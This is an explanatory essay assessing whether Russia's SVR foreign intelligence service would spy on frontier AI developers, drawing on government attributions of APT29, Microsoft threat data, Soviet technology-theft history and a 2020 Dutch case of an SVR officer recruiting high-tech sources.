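# Whether Russian foreign intelligence would target frontier AI developers

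## The SVR and what it would mean to target an AI developer

The Foreign Intelligence Service, known by its Russian initials as the SVR, is Russia's main civilian agency for spying abroad. It is best known for seeking political and diplomatic secrets, but its remit also covers economics and science. Over the past few years a small number of companies, most of them American, have built AI systems that governments now treat as strategically important. Nobody outside the Russian government can know directly whether the SVR would spy on these companies, or for what. Outsiders can try to infer an answer from the kind of service the SVR is, whom its hackers have targeted, and what an AI company holds that such a service would want.

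### One service among several

The SVR grew out of the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and intelligence service. After the Soviet collapse in 1991, the Russian state broke up the KGB, and its First Chief Directorate, the elite unit that ran foreign intelligence, became the SVR. Most of the domestic and counter-intelligence work eventually went to the Federal Security Service (FSB). Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, now officially called the Main Directorate of the General Staff, was never part of the KGB.

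Russia's SVR, GRU and FSB have separate official roles, but their work overlaps a good deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Foreign Intelligence Services* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, the SVR collects political, economic and scientific intelligence, the GRU covers military matters, and the FSB handles domestic security. But the FSB increasingly works abroad, above all in former Soviet countries, and all three services carry out hacking. The GRU also commands special forces and carries out sabotage and assassinations, often so brazenly that it exposes itself. The groups in the table come from a chart in the UK government's *Russia's FSB malign activity* (2023), and the targets come from the Estonian Information System Authority's *Russian bears in cyberspace*, last updated in February 2026.

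| Service | Main role | Hacking groups (UK government) | Main hacking targets (Estonian Information System Authority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVR | Civilian foreign intelligence | APT29, or Cozy Bear | EU and US governments, NGOs, energy, foreign and security policy institutions, technology and cloud providers |
| GRU | Military intelligence, sabotage, special forces | APT28, or Fancy Bear; Sandworm | For APT28: governments, defence industry, technology and logistics companies, critical infrastructure, NATO and EU bodies |
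| FSB | Domestic security, counter-intelligence, some foreign operations | Turla, or Venomous Bear; Star Blizzard | For Turla: foreign ministries, embassies, security agencies, international organisations, research institutions |

Technology companies appear in the rows for both the SVR and the GRU, so a Russian break-in at an AI company would not by itself show which service was responsible.

The SVR answers to the president, and Sergei Naryshkin has run it since 2016. The heads of the defence and security agencies also sit on the Security Council, which advises the president. The Council's permanent staff passes reporting to senior officials and coordinates operations among the services. The Congressional Research Service cites one leading observer who sees the Council as a coordinator and "enforcer" that does not make decisions itself. Its analyst also describes services that compete for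 Vladimir Putin's favour, coordinate poorly and duplicate one another's work. According to the analyst, some observers think the services also bend their reporting to suit what policymakers already believe. If this is right, interest in AI among Russia's leaders could lead two or three services to target the same company. A service might also target one without being asked, hoping for credit.

### How governments tie Midnight Blizzard to the SVR

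Most of what the public knows about SVR hacking concerns a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and other security firms call APT29 or Cozy Bear. Analysts name such a group when they see the same tools, infrastructure and habits recur across break-ins, but the name alone doesn't identify who employs the hackers. Attributing an intrusion to the SVR therefore requires judging both that the group carried it out and that the group is part of the SVR.

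Western governments have made the second judgement publicly and firmly, beginning with the SolarWinds case. Hackers had tampered with the American software company's product to reach the organisations that used it. In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration called the operation "likely of Russian origin". Three months later, in the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), the Biden administration formally named the SVR and stated that US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in the finding. The same day, in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), officials identified APT29 as the SVR unit behind the intrusion.

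The UK government's *Russia*, a press release of April 2021, gave a similar attribution: the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it "highly likely" that Russian foreign intelligence was responsible for SolarWinds. In February 2024 the NCSC made a stronger judgement about the whole group rather than one operation, that APT29 is "almost certainly part of the SVR". This appeared in *SVR Cyber Actors Adapt Tactics for Initial Cloud Access*, an advisory that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with its allies. Seven agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand agreed with the judgement.

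This attribution is about as solid as public attribution of a spy service gets, though none of these governments published the intelligence behind it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be, because they share much of their intelligence and may be relying on the same sources. Still, the position has held since April 2021, through one change of US administration, and security companies treat the names as interchangeable.

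Attributing a given intrusion to this group is a separate judgement, made afresh each time and usually less certain. Microsoft (2026) attributes a campaign against hotel and hospitality networks, under way since May 2026, to what it calls a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard, despite similarities to an earlier operation by Forest Blizzard, its name for APT28. RFE/RL's *An Audacious Cyber Hack By Russian Military Intelligence Sets Off Global Alarms* reports that British, Dutch and US authorities link APT28 to a GRU unit. The French security company Sekoia attributes another 2026 campaign, against smartphones, to APT29 with only medium to high confidence, according to Darik News' *Мащабна руска кибератака срещу Android i iOS* (2026). Sometimes investigators cannot link a group to a particular service. Dutch intelligence thinks that a newer group, Laundry Bear, is very likely a Russian state operation,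 but the Estonian Information System Authority still gives its affiliation as unknown.

### Frontier AI developers and model weights

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples, and people in the field often call them labs. There is no agreed cut-off, and the threshold rises as models improve. The group stays small mainly because of the cost of compute, the processing power used in training. Training a leading model takes very large numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Many more companies build products on top of these models or rent out the chips, but don't train frontier models themselves. Google does all three, so it would be harder to work out why a spy service had broken into it.

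Model weights are the numbers, billions of them or more, that determine how a trained model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the outputs are good, and it uses much of the compute. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without having paid for the training. The developer can't monitor how the copy is used or cut off access to it. The files don't include the training data, the code or the staff's knowledge of what works, and without these a thief has one model that becomes outdated and no easy way to build the next.

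Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can capture part of a model's ability without its weights. It requires only access to the product. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distillation using more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

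### Four things that "target" can mean

"Targeting an AI developer" could refer to quite different SVR operations, and someone could reasonably think one likely and another far-fetched.

One possible aim is to steal the developer's technology, whether weights, code or unpublished research. The SVR has some record of going after valuable science. CISA and its partners hold it responsible for activity against organisations developing COVID-19 vaccines. In the FBI's *Update on SVR Cyber Operations and Vulnerability Exploitation* (2024), US and British agencies list "technical data" among the things it seeks from technology companies and other chosen targets.

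Another is reading the mail of staff and executives. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024) reported that in January 2024 Microsoft found Midnight Blizzard inside its network, where the hackers had got into the accounts of some of its senior leaders. A similar operation against an AI lab need not involve any interest in how AI works, because the lab's executives talk to ministers, regulators and other firms, and those conversations would be worth reading in themselves.

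The SVR could also recruit an employee. It has long recruited agents, using officers under diplomatic cover in embassies and others with no visible link to Russia. An employee could explain what matters and answer follow-up questions, which is help the SVR could not get from stolen files. But recruitment has become harder. European countries had expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats by 2024, and the Congressional Research Service describes Russian services turning to criminals and other disposable proxies, most of whom have little or no training in espionage. These proxies may be capable of arson, but they seem poorly suited to the patient work of recruiting a machine-learning engineer.

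Finally, the SVR might target a developer only to reach its customers, as it did with SolarWinds. The UK government said that 18,000 organisations were affected, including US government departments, while the White House said the SVR had gained the ability to spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. Both figures describe exposure, not how many victims the SVR went on to search. It has used much smaller firms the same way. According to the FBI and its partner agencies, in 2023 it took over the Microsoft accounts of small businesses and used them to approach government agencies and technology companies. A lab whose models run inside ministries and large firms could offer a similar route, depending on how much access customers give it.

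One break-in can serve several of these ends, and the US and British agencies list foreign intelligence, technical data and onward access together as reasons for attacking the same kinds of organisation. They also separate "targets of intent", which the SVR picks, from "targets of opportunity", which it hits because their systems are vulnerable. Software development firms were among the opportunistic victims in 2023, so even a confirmed SVR intrusion at a lab would not prove that the SVR had singled it out.

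Using a lab's product to hack someone else is not one of the four. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that an actor it associates with Midnight Blizzard had used its Claude models as a tool against Ukrainian and European governments, which were the targets. The Internazionale headline blurs this by referring to "campaigns targeting its Claude models", a phrase that fits the alleged Chinese copying reasonably well but hardly fits the Russian hacking.

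### Three views, and what evidence there is

The first view is that the SVR wants political intelligence above all and would value a lab chiefly for what its people know about governments. The second is that acquiring foreign technology is part of the SVR's job, both by Russian law and by tradition, and that advanced AI is an obvious target. The third, which is compatible with either of the others, is that China is the main spying threat to AI developers and Russia a minor one. The first two views differ mainly on what an SVR officer with access to a lab would look for first, and whether the service would spend scarce people and effort to get that access.

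The evidence on priorities is indirect. Laws allow the SVR to do nearly everything a foreign intelligence service might want, so they give little indication of which tasks matter most. Speeches by Russian leaders are better evidence of what the state wants, but leaders choose what to say in public. Court cases can be far more specific, because an indictment has to describe particular acts by particular people. RFE/RL notes, for example, that US prosecutors charged 12 people they identified as GRU officers over the hacking of the Democratic Party in 2016. Such an indictment is still an accusation, and suspects in Russia rarely stand trial.

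Government attributions have authority because they draw on secret intelligence, but readers cannot check that intelligence. Governments also make attributions for reasons other than informing the public. The Biden administration, for example, named the SVR on the day it announced sanctions and expelled ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission in Washington. Reports by companies such as Microsoft and Anthropic often draw more directly on the evidence an operation leaves. But each company sees mainly its own systems and customers, and Microsoft also sells security products.

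The SVR's tasking, the instructions that tell it what to collect, would settle the matter, but it is secret. Analysts have to work backwards from known victims, who are a skewed sample because they come from operations that somebody caught, and hacking leaves traces that a quiet conversation with an employee does not. Microsoft wrote in October 2024 that Midnight Blizzard's objectives "rarely change", and its list of usual targets (governments, diplomats, NGOs, IT service providers) fits the political view well. That is good evidence of what the SVR's hackers have wanted since 2018, which is as far back as Microsoft traces the group's espionage. It is weaker evidence about AI labs, because for much of that period governments had little interest in their models.

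## The view that the SVR wants political intelligence first

Many people who track the SVR's hackers think the hackers are mainly after political secrets, such as what foreign governments want, what they would settle for, and what they tell their allies in private. They base this on the many organisations the hackers have broken into or tried to break into. If these people are right, an AI developer would matter to the SVR mostly for what its staff know about governments, and much less for its models.

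### Ministries, embassies and parties

Diplomats are the clearest case. The Estonian Information System Authority, which handles cybersecurity for the Estonian state, says they have been a strategic priority for Russian state hackers for years and remained one in 2025. That year APT29 kept sending phishing emails, which trick the recipient into opening a harmful link or file, to people who work in European diplomacy. The hackers posed as foreign ministries or similar bodies and sent invitations to official events. When the trick worked, they could monitor the person's correspondence, collect documents, and use the account to prepare the next attack.

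According to the Estonian agency, spying on ministries and embassies gives Moscow early information on political positions, government decision-making, relations between allies and discussions about Ukraine. The FSB's group Venomous Bear also pursued diplomats in 2025, but it concentrated on embassies and staff inside Russia, while the SVR's APT29 mostly wrote to EU diplomats abroad. That both services targeted diplomats suggests that the demand comes from above and isn't just one service's habit, although rivalry between the services could produce the same result.

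Political parties have also been targets. In December 2016 the US government reported that APT29 had entered the systems of an American political party in the summer of 2015, and that APT28 had followed in the spring of 2016. The report did not name the victim, which was the Democratic National Committee, the Democratic Party's governing body. The case became famous because stolen documents appeared in public during the election campaign, and US prosecutors later charged GRU officers. By the time the documents appeared, APT29 had been inside for most of a year and, as far as anyone has shown, had published nothing, which is what one would expect of a service that wanted to keep collecting intelligence.

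The pattern predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Fortune (2021) reported that in the year to June 2021, the Russian state hackers Microsoft detected mostly targeted government agencies and think tanks in the United States, followed by Ukraine, Britain and the European members of NATO. The war has since shaped the choice of targets more visibly. Microsoft (2025), in its annual Digital Defense Report, found that outside Ukraine the ten countries most affected by Russian state hacking all belonged to NATO, and that the threat there was almost entirely espionage. The FBI and its US and British partners wrote in October 2024 that SVR hacking against Ukraine had continued since 2021, probably in support of the war. The hackers Anthropic caught using Claude, whom it associates with Midnight Blizzard, were also targeting Ukrainian and European governments.

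### What Microsoft's figures count

Microsoft's yearly breakdown by sector is the best public source on how often Russian hackers choose a ministry over, say, a software company, which lists of incidents can't show. Each percentage is a share of the warnings Microsoft issues when it sees hackers working for a state targeting a customer, so it doesn't measure how many break-ins succeeded or how much effort the hackers spent. The Russian column in the table, which covers the year to June 2025, also combines the SVR, GRU and FSB.

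| Sector | Russian state hackers | Chinese state hackers | All state hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 25% | 10% | 12% |
| Think tanks and NGOs | 13% | 9% | 7% |
| Research and academia | 13% | 6% | 14% |
| IT | 10% | 23% | 26% |
| Energy | 5% | not in top ten | 3% |
| Manufacturing | 3% | 9% | 6% |
| Defence industry | 3% | not in top ten | 3% |

Governments, think tanks and NGOs received 38% of the warnings about Russian hackers, and intergovernmental organisations another 2%. The first three received 19% of the warnings about Chinese hackers. The IT sector, where most people would put an AI developer, received 10% of the Russian warnings and more than twice that share of the Chinese ones. Microsoft thinks Russian hackers favoured governments, think tanks and similar organisations because of their intelligence value to Russia during the war. It also judges that, across all states,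 only a minority of attacks, such as those on the defence industry, sought proprietary information for economic advantage.

The ranking by country also supports this view. The United States accounted for 20% of the Russian warnings, Britain 12%, Ukraine 11%, Germany 6% and Belgium 5%. Belgium probably ranks ahead of France, Italy and Poland, which are much larger and had 3% each, because the main EU institutions and NATO's headquarters are in Brussels.

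Microsoft reported two figures for Ukraine's share of Russian operations in the same year, the 11% and a separately tracked 25%. Microsoft (2026), the next edition, came out this October and covers July 2025 to June 2026. In that period Ukraine took 14% of Russian state activity, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine 3rd in world for recorded cyberattacks* (2026), and the United States 21%, according to 24 Kanal's *Україна опинилася в трійці головних мішеней хакерів* (2026). The 14% is probably comparable to the 11%, since the American shares in the two years are so close. If so, Ukraine's share rose slightly, and the gap between 25% and 14% doesn't indicate a loss of interest in Ukraine.

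Press coverage of the 2026 edition reports that 27% of recorded activity worldwide targeted governments, up from 17% a year earlier. That figure covers attackers in general, so it can't replace the 25% in the table. The coverage describes Russia's activity but gives no separate figure for it. According to *L'AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina* (2026), from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, Microsoft found that Russia still devotes a significant part of its operations to Ukraine and the countries that support it, while China leans towards political, technological and industrial espionage.

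### Why the SVR might rank things this way

Any account of the reasons is a reconstruction, since the SVR's instructions are secret, but the pattern isn't hard to make sense of.

The SVR works for a president who was a KGB officer and later ran the FSB. According to the Congressional Research Service, he appears to attach special importance to the intelligence services. They compete for access to him and the people around him, and political reporting seems to be a good way to get it. The FSB's foreign branch, known as the Fifth Service, reportedly played a key role in advising Russian policymakers before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A report on what Washington is about to offer can help the president the same day, whereas a stolen AI model needs engineers, a data centre and a ministry willing to pay before there is anything to show him, and by then someone else may get the credit.

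In *International Security and Estonia 2026* (2026), the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service says it believes that the Kremlin is only feigning interest in peace talks over Ukraine, to buy time and to restore relations with the United States, which Moscow still regards as its principal adversary. It says the Kremlin also wants an early end to sanctions and hopes to widen what it sees as rifts between the United States and Europe. Knowing exactly where those rifts are would help the Kremlin widen them.

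Estonia has its own reasons to take a bleak view of Russian intentions, but the point about intelligence doesn't depend on whether the talks are a sham. A Russian negotiator who sincerely wanted a deal would be just as keen to know the other side's limits.

Political intelligence is also usually more urgent than a stolen model. A government's negotiating position loses most of its value once the meeting is over, so the hackers have to hold on to the mailboxes they have and keep finding new ones, which would explain why European diplomats go on getting fake invitations. A stolen model also loses value as better ones come out, but over months rather than days, so the theft could usually wait. If the SVR has a limited number of good hackers, urgent work will tend to displace work that can wait. The number it has is not public, and with enough of them it would not have to choose.

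The services may also divide the labour. Russia's arms industry depends on smuggled dual-use goods (civilian products that also have military uses), and the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service says Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, plays an active part in supplying them. If the GRU already supplies the technology most urgently needed for the war, the SVR has less reason to divert people to acquiring technology. This argument is limited, because smuggling components and stealing research are different jobs.

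### What it would mean for an AI lab

The Estonian Information System Authority takes roughly this view of APT29. Microsoft takes it of Russian state hackers in general, and says their scope was until recently "mostly limited to conventional political targets". Neither discusses what this would mean for AI developers when describing whom Russia targets. Extending this view from embassies to AI labs is an inference, and it could be wrong if the SVR sees labs as a different kind of target.

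If this view is right, the SVR would care most about the people at a lab who deal with governments: the chief executive, the policy staff, the lawyers who talk to regulators and those who manage government contracts. It would want continuous access to their email, calendars and drafts, especially in the weeks before a summit or a new law. It would be less interested in a researcher with access to the model weights than in a policy adviser with good contacts. The break-in to the accounts of Microsoft's senior leaders fits this view.

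If the SVR wants political intelligence first, it would start with the company closest to the US government, not the one with the best model, as it would if it wanted technology. It might pass over an excellent lab that few officials call. Think tanks that work on AI policy talk to many of the same officials and probably have less money for security, so some of them could be more attractive targets than any lab.

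Taken strictly, the political view suggests that the SVR would have little interest in AI labs. Labs know about governments second-hand, and a foreign ministry's own correspondence is a better source on what that ministry intends. A lab becomes worth targeting if it is easier to get into than the ministry, or if it knows something that no single ministry does, such as what several governments have each told it in confidence.

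Model weights would be near the bottom of the SVR's list of targets because they contain no information about what any government plans to do. Copying them could also put more valuable access at risk, such as access to the chief executive's email, because moving very large files out of a closely watched company is likely to be noticed. The FBI and its partners say that SVR hackers put heavy emphasis on staying anonymous and undetected, and rush to destroy evidence when they suspect that someone has noticed them.

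Political and technical secrets are harder to separate in AI than in a field like jet engines. Governments increasingly base decisions on what they expect the next models to be able to do, so an SVR officer with purely political instructions would want to know that too. He could learn it from a test report or a briefing written for officials, without the model itself. An interest in a lab's unpublished results would therefore fit either view, but copying the weights would be hard to explain as political collection.

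### Where the case is weak

Published lists of victims overrepresent governments. Governments have agencies whose job is to investigate break-ins, and they often have political reasons to announce them. A company that has lost research may keep quiet because of its customers and investors, or may never find out. The Estonian account of 2025 comes from a government agency whose main concern is the security of the Estonian state, so its emphasis on embassies is unsurprising.

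Microsoft's figures partly avoid this problem, because the company can count a target even if the victim never goes public. But an AI lab that ran its own systems, or rented them from one of Microsoft's competitors, would hardly appear in them. The sector labels are also vague, since a university can be a target for its physicists or for its experts on Russia. The sectors that might hold useful technology (research, IT, energy, manufacturing and the defence industry) together account for 34% of the Russian warnings, not far below the 40% for the openly political ones. Some of the 34% certainly has other explanations, because hackers also go after IT firms to reach their clients, and sometimes the purpose isn't espionage. Russian hackers attacked Poland's energy industry in December 2025, for example, which 24 Kanal describes as a warning to states that support Ukraine.

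The number of detected hacking attempts can also mislead readers about the SVR's priorities. Fortune reported that Russia accounted for 58% of the state-backed hacking Microsoft detected in the year to June 2021 and China for less than a tenth, but that Chinese hackers got in 44% of the time and Russian hackers 32%. Phishing a few hundred diplomats takes little effort and produces many warnings, while a single long, careful operation against a technology company would produce very few and might still occupy more of the SVR's best people.

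The evidence that fits the political view least well is the advisory that the FBI, the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command's National Mission Force and Britain's NCSC issued on 10 October 2024. Unlike Microsoft's sector figures, it concerns the SVR alone. It lists the SVR's deliberate targets as government and diplomatic bodies, technology companies, think tanks, international organisations and cleared defence contractors, which are firms with permission to handle classified material. Technology companies come second, although nothing suggests that the order is a ranking.

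The opportunistic victims are weaker evidence of what the SVR wants, since they may only have been convenient. In 2023 they included an energy trade association, hosting companies and makers of tools, as well as software developers. The SVR uses such victims to host its own infrastructure or to try to reach other networks. But the intended targets of the campaign it ran from small businesses' accounts that year included technology and manufacturing firms as well as government agencies and NGOs.

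In their opening summary, the agencies go further and name defence, technology and finance, but not government, as the sectors that SVR hackers have consistently targeted since at least 2021. This may partly reflect the advisory's audience. It is written for people who defend computer networks, many of them in private companies, and the agencies would naturally stress the sectors that most need the warning. The advisory contains no numbers, so readers can't tell whether technology companies make up a twentieth of the SVR's chosen targets or a third.

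Someone who holds the political view can explain most of the technology companies as routes to other targets, as SolarWinds was. The "technical data" that the agencies also mention is harder to explain. They don't define the term, which could mean system details and code that help hackers break into the next victim, or designs and research that Russia wants for its own use. At least some of it is probably the second kind, because the list includes defence contractors, and what they have to steal is largely engineering. The SVR could still put political intelligence first, but that would not be a reason for an AI developer to think its weights are safe.

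Microsoft also noticed a modest increase in Russian attacks on smaller businesses in countries that support Ukraine, and suggests that the hackers may see them as a way into larger organisations that takes fewer resources. These figures and lists all concern hacking, so they would look much the same if the SVR collected political secrets by computer and technology mostly through people.

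## The view that stealing technology is part of the SVR's job

Some of the evidence that stealing technology is a standing duty of the SVR comes from cases such as an officer paying an engineer for documents, which counts of hacking attempts miss. The rest comes from Russian law, Russian leaders' public statements to and about the SVR, and Soviet history. If this view is right, the SVR would want a lab's models and research for their own sake, regardless of what the lab's staff know about governments.

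### What the law and the president ask for

The SVR's tasks under a law that President Boris Yeltsin signed on 10 January 1996 include collecting military, strategic, economic, scientific and technological intelligence. Russia therefore treats stealing a foreign company's research as ordinary, lawful work for an SVR officer. The list may be broad partly because the SVR's own leadership wrote the previous law, in 1992. The 1996 law puts the president in overall charge of foreign intelligence, so his requests are a better guide to the SVR's priorities than the list.

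Putin made some of these requests publicly in a speech at SVR headquarters on 30 June 2022, four months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The speech marked the centenary of "illegal" intelligence, the work of officers who live abroad without diplomatic cover. Putin said that helping the country's industrial and technological development and strengthening its defences was still "one of the priorities" of the service, and that sanctions made it especially important (official transcript, *Vladimir Putin congratulated current staff and veterans of the Foreign Intelligence Service*, President of Russia, 2022). He also praised earlier undercover officers for helping Soviet industry and science during the Cold War.

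But when Putin described what he wanted from the SVR, he said he meant "first of all" national security and prompt information about the military and geostrategic plans of states that might threaten Russia. Then came the world economy, technology and terrorism, in that order. An anniversary speech isn't an instruction, and the order of its topics may not mean much, but "first of all" fairly clearly marks a priority. *Putin tells intelligence agents they have mission to help Russian industrial development* (2022), a short report by the state news agency TASS, left out everything except the industrial task, so its readers would have got a stronger impression of that task's importance than the whole speech gives.

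Putin also said the SVR's staff had grown over the previous few years. If that is true, it weakens the argument that urgent political work crowds out stealing technology, since a larger service can do more of both.

In December 2025, SVR director Sergei Naryshkin wrote in the service's magazine that synthetic biology, robotics and AI-based control systems were provoking a new arms race and changing how countries fight wars, according to TASS's *AI-based robotics to trigger new round of arms race*. He complained that the industrialised countries now develop even advanced civilian technology in secret, and that high-tech potential remains concentrated in the West. The leading AI labs fit that complaint well, since most of them keep the weights of their best models private. But "control systems" suggests drones and other weapons more than language models, and TASS's summary doesn't mention AI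 companies.

Naryshkin also said that scientific and technical intelligence helps the state set science policy, decide where to concentrate researchers and money, and manage the risks of investing in research. Intelligence can serve these purposes even if Russia doesn't copy the technology. For example, a Russian ministry deciding what to fund would gain a good deal from knowing which lines of research an American lab had tried and abandoned, or what its unreleased models could do in tests.

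Naryshkin made a more general statement in the same magazine. TASS's *Russia never interferes in internal affairs of other countries* reports that he defined the task of foreign intelligence as telling Russia's leaders about the real state of affairs abroad and "the true intentions of the foreign authorities". He added that scientific and technical intelligence continues in the tradition of earlier generations. A director writing in the SVR's own magazine will probably praise every department, so this is weak evidence about how he divides the budget. It does show that the SVR still presents collecting foreign science as a current, named part of its work.

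### How the Soviet Union organised technology theft

The tradition Naryshkin refers to is unusually well documented because of Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated the Western technology the agency collected. French intelligence recruited him in 1981 and called him Farewell. According to *The Farewell Dossier* (Weiss, 1995), Vetrov photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents, and President François Mitterrand told President Ronald Reagan about him that summer. The documents named about 250 officers of Line X, the section that collected technology from KGB posts abroad, and Western governments expelled many Soviet technology spies as a result. The documents are probably incomplete. For instance, they contain nothing about technology for missile submarines, which the Soviet navy had strong reason to want.

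In September 1985 the US Office of the Secretary of Defense published *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a detailed account of the whole system. According to the New York Times (1985), the report was based largely on internal Soviet documents that assessed how well the programme was working.

The process started when engineers at design bureaus in 12 defence industries asked for the Western equipment or documents they wanted. The Military Industrial Commission, or VPK, which coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons, turned these requests into a list of requirements, with details such as a priority and a spending limit. Some entries named the foreign firm, or even the person, that had the item. The commission then assigned the requirements to the KGB, the GRU, the intelligence services of the Soviet Union's East European allies, and at least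 four other Soviet agencies, including the State Committee for Science and Technology.

The State Committee also processed the material collected and monitored how well industry absorbed it. Ministries evaluated the material they received, and every year the commission reported the results, including the money saved, to the top leaders of the government and the Communist Party. The collecting agencies received copies, so the KGB could see how useful its deliveries had been. The table shows three of the requests that the Office of the Secretary of Defense published.

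| Wanted | Who asked | Purpose or result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents on IBM's 370 computers (mid-1970s) | Ministry of the Radio Industry | Soviet engineers used the 370 as the model for their own "Ryad" computers |
| Memory for a cruise missile's onboard computer (late 1970s) | Ministries of Aviation, Communications Equipment and Electronics | Navigation for long-range missiles; the commission gave it top priority |
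| An American machine for testing memory chips (early 1980s) | Ministry of the Electronics Industry | Soviet engineers obtained one and copied its design, saving several hundred person-years of work |

The Soviet state reserved about half a billion roubles a year for the programme, a sum American analysts equated to $1.4 billion. In the early 1980s the programme brought in roughly 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year, and Soviet military researchers used about a fifth of the documents and half of the hardware. Between 1976 and 1980 it fully satisfied more than 3,500 collection requirements, 60% to 70% of them through intelligence services, including the East European ones. Soviet evaluators considered only 5% to 10% of the satisfied requirements most significant for military research, and the intelligence services had satisfied about 90% of those.

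The people who placed the requests mainly gained time. Soviet engineers estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years. Over 5,000 military research projects a year benefited in some way in the early 1980s. But according to the Los Angeles Times (1985), only 5% of these projects began because of Western technology, while in 66% it raised the technical level of work already under way.

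Both sources of these figures had reasons to exaggerate. Soviet managers tended to inflate the savings they reported, as the Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged, although it thought the estimates in this programme looked conservative. The Reagan administration wanted to stop the losses and published the study partly to persuade people that this was necessary. But the broad picture of engineers making requests and spies filling them doesn't depend on the totals.

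The state also bought technology openly when it could. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the State Committee turned to the intelligence services when it could not get something by open or legal means. A service that followed the same rule today would not steal open-weight AI models and would concentrate on what the labs don't release.

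Most of the Soviet requests for technology were for hardware alone. A machine was more immediately useful than instructions for building one, because engineers could take it apart or use it right away. They copied many chips, including Intel's 8080A processor, which they modified but gave an equivalent of the American part number to avoid confusion. By 1985 the American analysts expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master the manufacturing steps, which would require better Western machines.

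Model weights would be easier to exploit in one respect, because people can use a copied model without understanding how it works. However, Russia is short of the chips needed to run one.

### What the SVR inherited

Published accounts of the SVR's structure in the 1990s list a Directorate X for scientific and technical intelligence, so the service kept a branch for this work after the Soviet collapse. But it lost much of what had made the old system productive. East European services, whose countries now belong to NATO, had done part of the collecting, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought the KGB probably got a larger share of its results from them than the GRU did. Recent expulsions have also left the SVR with fewer officers under diplomatic cover in Europe. The KGB's record is good evidence that the SVR regards stealing technology as normal, but it is a poor guide to how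 much the SVR can steal now.

It is also unclear whether anyone sends the SVR lists like the commission's. In the Soviet Union, the KGB looked for a technology only after an engineer had asked for it. If that still holds, the SVR's interest in a frontier model would depend heavily on whether somebody in Russian industry or the armed forces had requested one.

CISA and its partners say the SVR's hackers targeted organisations that were developing COVID-19 vaccines, which is probably the closest parallel to what an AI lab might face. Within a few months of the first outbreak, every major government wanted to know about vaccine research. The SVR had used its hackers mainly to read diplomats' mail, but it could evidently direct them at scientists too. The case doesn't clearly favour either view, though. Russia was developing its own vaccines and could have used the research, but it also had political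 reasons to want to know when its rivals would have a vaccine and which countries they would supply.

### The Dutch network of 2020

The clearest case of the SVR collecting information about AI itself comes from the Netherlands. In December 2020 the Dutch General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) announced that it had broken up a substantial network of sources run by an SVR officer, who was spying on science and technology while accredited as a diplomat at the Russian embassy in The Hague. All of his sources worked or had worked in the Dutch high-tech sector, and he had paid some of them. The AIVD's director said it had seen relatively intensive contact in at least ten cases. A second SVR officer at the embassy played a supporting role.

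The officer's interests included artificial intelligence, semiconductors and nanotechnology, all of which have military and civilian uses. The AIVD thought he had very likely harmed the organisations where his sources worked, and possibly the Dutch economy and national security too.

Neither officer stood trial. The foreign ministry declared both persona non grata, the usual procedure for diplomats, and they had to leave the country. The AIVD approached the sources to stop their activities. It reported some sources to the companies and the higher-education institution involved, and reported one to the immigration service, which could take legal action against that person. Spying for a foreign service was not in itself a crime in the Netherlands at the time, although betraying state or trade secrets was. The government used the case to start work on a new law.

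This is better evidence than most on the subject. The AIVD watched specific people working for a specific service, so there is no risk of mistaking one hacking group for another. It also shows the SVR doing in person what it might not do by computer, which Microsoft's warnings about hacking would not have covered.

The AIVD has not named the companies. The Dutch newspaper NRC first wrote that the spies were probably targeting organisations such as ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Eindhoven University of Technology. Both organisations said that they had no part in the case and that the suggestion was unfounded, and NRC deleted the passage the next morning, according to *NRC removes suggestion of role TU/e and ASML in espionage incident* in the university's own magazine, Cursor. The published facts therefore don't support any claim that the SVR was after ASML's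 technology in this case.

The officer's questions show that the SVR was interested in AI by 2020, before most governments treated it as urgent. The AIVD did not say which kind of AI he asked about, and the case does not show that he wanted anything like a frontier lab's model weights. In 2020 the public knew little about language models, and "artificial intelligence" could mean software for recognising faces, inspecting chips or guiding a drone.

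His list of subjects also reflected his posting in The Hague, since the Netherlands has a strong chip industry but no frontier AI developer on the scale of the American ones. An SVR officer with the same instructions in San Francisco would be unlikely to ignore the AI labs there.

### Do sanctions make theft essential?

KCSI, an intelligence-studies centre at King's College London, gives the most direct argument that Russia needs to steal AI. It says that the Soviet Union turned to theft when the West restricted exports, and that this need faded after 1991, once the West began to sell freely. Sanctions after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and far heavier ones after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, brought back the conditions that had led to theft.

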